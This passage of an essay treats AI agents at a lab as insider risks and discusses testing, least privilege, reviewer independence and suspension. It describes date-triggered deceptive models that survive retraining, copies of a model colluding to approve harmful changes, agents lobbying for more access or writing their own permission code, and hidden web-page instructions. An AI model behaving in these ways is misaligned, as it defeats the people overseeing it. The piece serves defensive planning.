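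Nadella's most useful point is that controls on what a model can do must sit outside it. A model told not to open the weights could still open them unless its account lacks permission. Microsoft sells access-control software, so it would gain if companies took this advice, but the advice is sound. Nadella sets aside the problem of making models share their developers' aims. That is reasonable for a company that buys a model, but a lab that trains one can also work on that problem.

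### Testing instead of vetting

None of the usual background checks, such as calling previous employers, applies directly to an AI model. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, could serve as a kind of CV. However, the developer writes the model card and, like a job applicant writing a CV, has the most to gain from a favorable description.

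A lab has a big advantage over a nuclear plant in testing, because it can put a model in the same tempting situation thousands of times and change one detail each time. Offering a fake bribe is a routine test for a model, though it would be troubling to try on a researcher.

Even so, a clean test result may provide limited assurance. If a model completes 10,000 tests without misusing its access, its true misuse rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 tasks, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million monthly tasks would produce about 300 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way in both. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer cite, researchers trained models to change their behavior after a certain date, which a tester who used only earlier dates would have missed. Further training did not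 reliably remove the deception.

A nuclear plant repeats its checks on employees every three or five years. An agent can change in an afternoon when the lab installs a new version of the model, so the lab should retest it after each update instead of on a fixed schedule. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade can introduce new risks if it gets less scrutiny than the original model did. They also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep editing an agent's standing instructions until it behaves differently. A lab that edits these instructions ten times a day can't run every test each time. Under a graded approach, it could run a short set of automated tests after small edits and the full set after a new model or permission.

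Retesting can't catch an agent that goes wrong halfway through a task because of something it has just read, so the lab has to rely on limits and monitoring for those cases.

### Permissions and logs

Least privilege applies to agents almost unchanged. An agent that is fixing a chart on a dashboard needs to read some results and edit one folder, and it can lose both permissions when it finishes. Engineers would hate having to request access 200 times a day, but an agent doesn't get annoyed. Reviewing that many requests would annoy a human approver, so automatic rules should handle the routine ones and leave the unusual ones to people.

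Each agent also needs its own identity. If an agent copies a restricted file under an engineer's login, the log will show that the engineer copied it. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent should have its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

Agents can accumulate access just as employees do. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI system persuading a manager that it can't do its job without more access. Most such claims will be true, so people will get used to granting the requests. Someone other than the engineer waiting for the result should decide whether to grant them.

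At a lab where agents write most of the code, they may also write the code that enforces their own permissions. Controls outside the model are less independent if the model wrote them. The lab should keep the software for permissions and logging in a separate repository that agents can't change without approval from people who understand the code.

It is unclear how far a lab can restrict its agents' access before they stop being useful. An agent that only repairs charts needs very little access, but one that runs a research project from start to finish may need nearly as much as a researcher has. A lab could split the project among several agents with different permissions. Whether that protects the lab depends on whether the agents would act together, which may be more likely if they are all the same model.

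### When the reviewer is a copy of the author

Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer check every proposed change to its code. According to The Next Web, the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is a good result, since those bugs had gotten past whatever checks existed at the time. But it only measures how well the reviewer finds mistakes, so it doesn't show what would happen if one copy of Claude reviewed a harmful change written by another.

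The two-person rule works because two employees picked at random are unlikely to both be corrupt. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so whatever leads one to write a harmful change may lead the other to approve it. Copies of a misaligned model wouldn't need to communicate to do this, whereas a human insider who wants an accomplice has to approach colleagues who may report the attempt.

Suppose a reviewer normally misses 10 percent of harmful changes, but half of these changes come from a flaw that every copy shares and that makes every copy approve them. Adding reviewers then hardly helps:

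| Number of reviewers | Missed, if their errors are independent | Missed, if they are copies of the author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | About 50% |

One remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other, and Nadella says no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. This is easy for most companies, but an AI lab that sent its training code to a competitor's model would be handing the competitor the code it wants to protect. The lab could run a model with publicly available weights on its own servers, though such a model may be too weak to spot a subtle flaw. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they probably miss some of the same flaws.

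Nadella warns that using models to check models can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque system watching another. People therefore have to review some of the work themselves. If a lab merges 5,000 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing every change would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. Two or three could review the 100 most sensitive changes, such as those that affect the weights, the logs or the permissions. They should also review a few randomly chosen changes, in case a harmful one wasn't classed as sensitive.

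### Stopping an agent

A nuclear plant can suspend one technician and keep running. If one agent misbehaves because of an instruction hidden in a web page, the lab can likewise stop that agent and block the page. But if the cause is in the model, every copy has it, and the lab has to suspend them all. For a company whose model writes 80 percent of its code, this would be like sending home most of its engineers on the same day. Managers would be under great pressure to dismiss the incident as a fluke.

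A lab can make that decision easier by keeping an older model ready to take over and agreeing in advance which behaviors would trigger a suspension, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for the government. It should also practice suspending agents, because an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave the data inconsistent, and staff who have seen that happen will hesitate to suspend an agent.

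### Where the comparison breaks down

If each of 300 employees had an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to misuse their access, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one was willing. If a lab instead ran 300 copies of a model that had a 1 percent chance of being willing to misuse its access, the chance that any copy was willing would stay at about 1 percent, but in that case all 300 would be. Running fewer copies would therefore limit the damage without making misuse less likely.

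Fear of being caught is also a much weaker deterrent for a model than for an employee. A model can't lose its job or go to prison, and Martin and Mercer point out that nobody has settled who should answer for what it does. They suggest aiming deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate it. A lab should therefore count on cameras and logs only to detect a model's acts, not to deter them.

A model has no criminal record, though Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a similar record for models. It could be more useful than a person's record because an incident at one company would be a warning to everyone using the same model, but it would go out of date with every new version.

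In other ways, agents are easier to guard against than people. A lab can record everything an agent reads, writes and runs, then replay the task to see where it went wrong, which no employee would accept. False alarms also do less harm, because wrongly pausing an agent delays work but doesn't ruin anyone's career, so the lab can make its alarms much more sensitive. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but Nadella and Martin and Mercer both caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The logs also contain what employees typed, so someone who asks an agent to help draft a complaint to a regulator needs the same protection from snooping as someone who writes it alone.

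Unlike a script, an AI agent chooses its own steps, so a security team has to plan for actions that nobody specified in advance. Some IT professionals still reject the comparison with an insider altogether. They see an agent as a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and object that calling it an insider credits it with a will of its own. They have a point about responsibility, because people who gave an agent too much access can use "the AI did it" as an excuse.

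Calling an AI agent an "insider" could also make broad access seem normal. Companies restrict customers with automatic limits that apply whatever the customer types, but rely on review and trust for employees because employees need more freedom. A lab that thinks of its agents as staff may skip the stricter limits even for jobs where they would work. It would be safer to treat each agent like a customer at first, and to widen its access only when a specific task requires it and a named employee agrees to take responsibility for the result.
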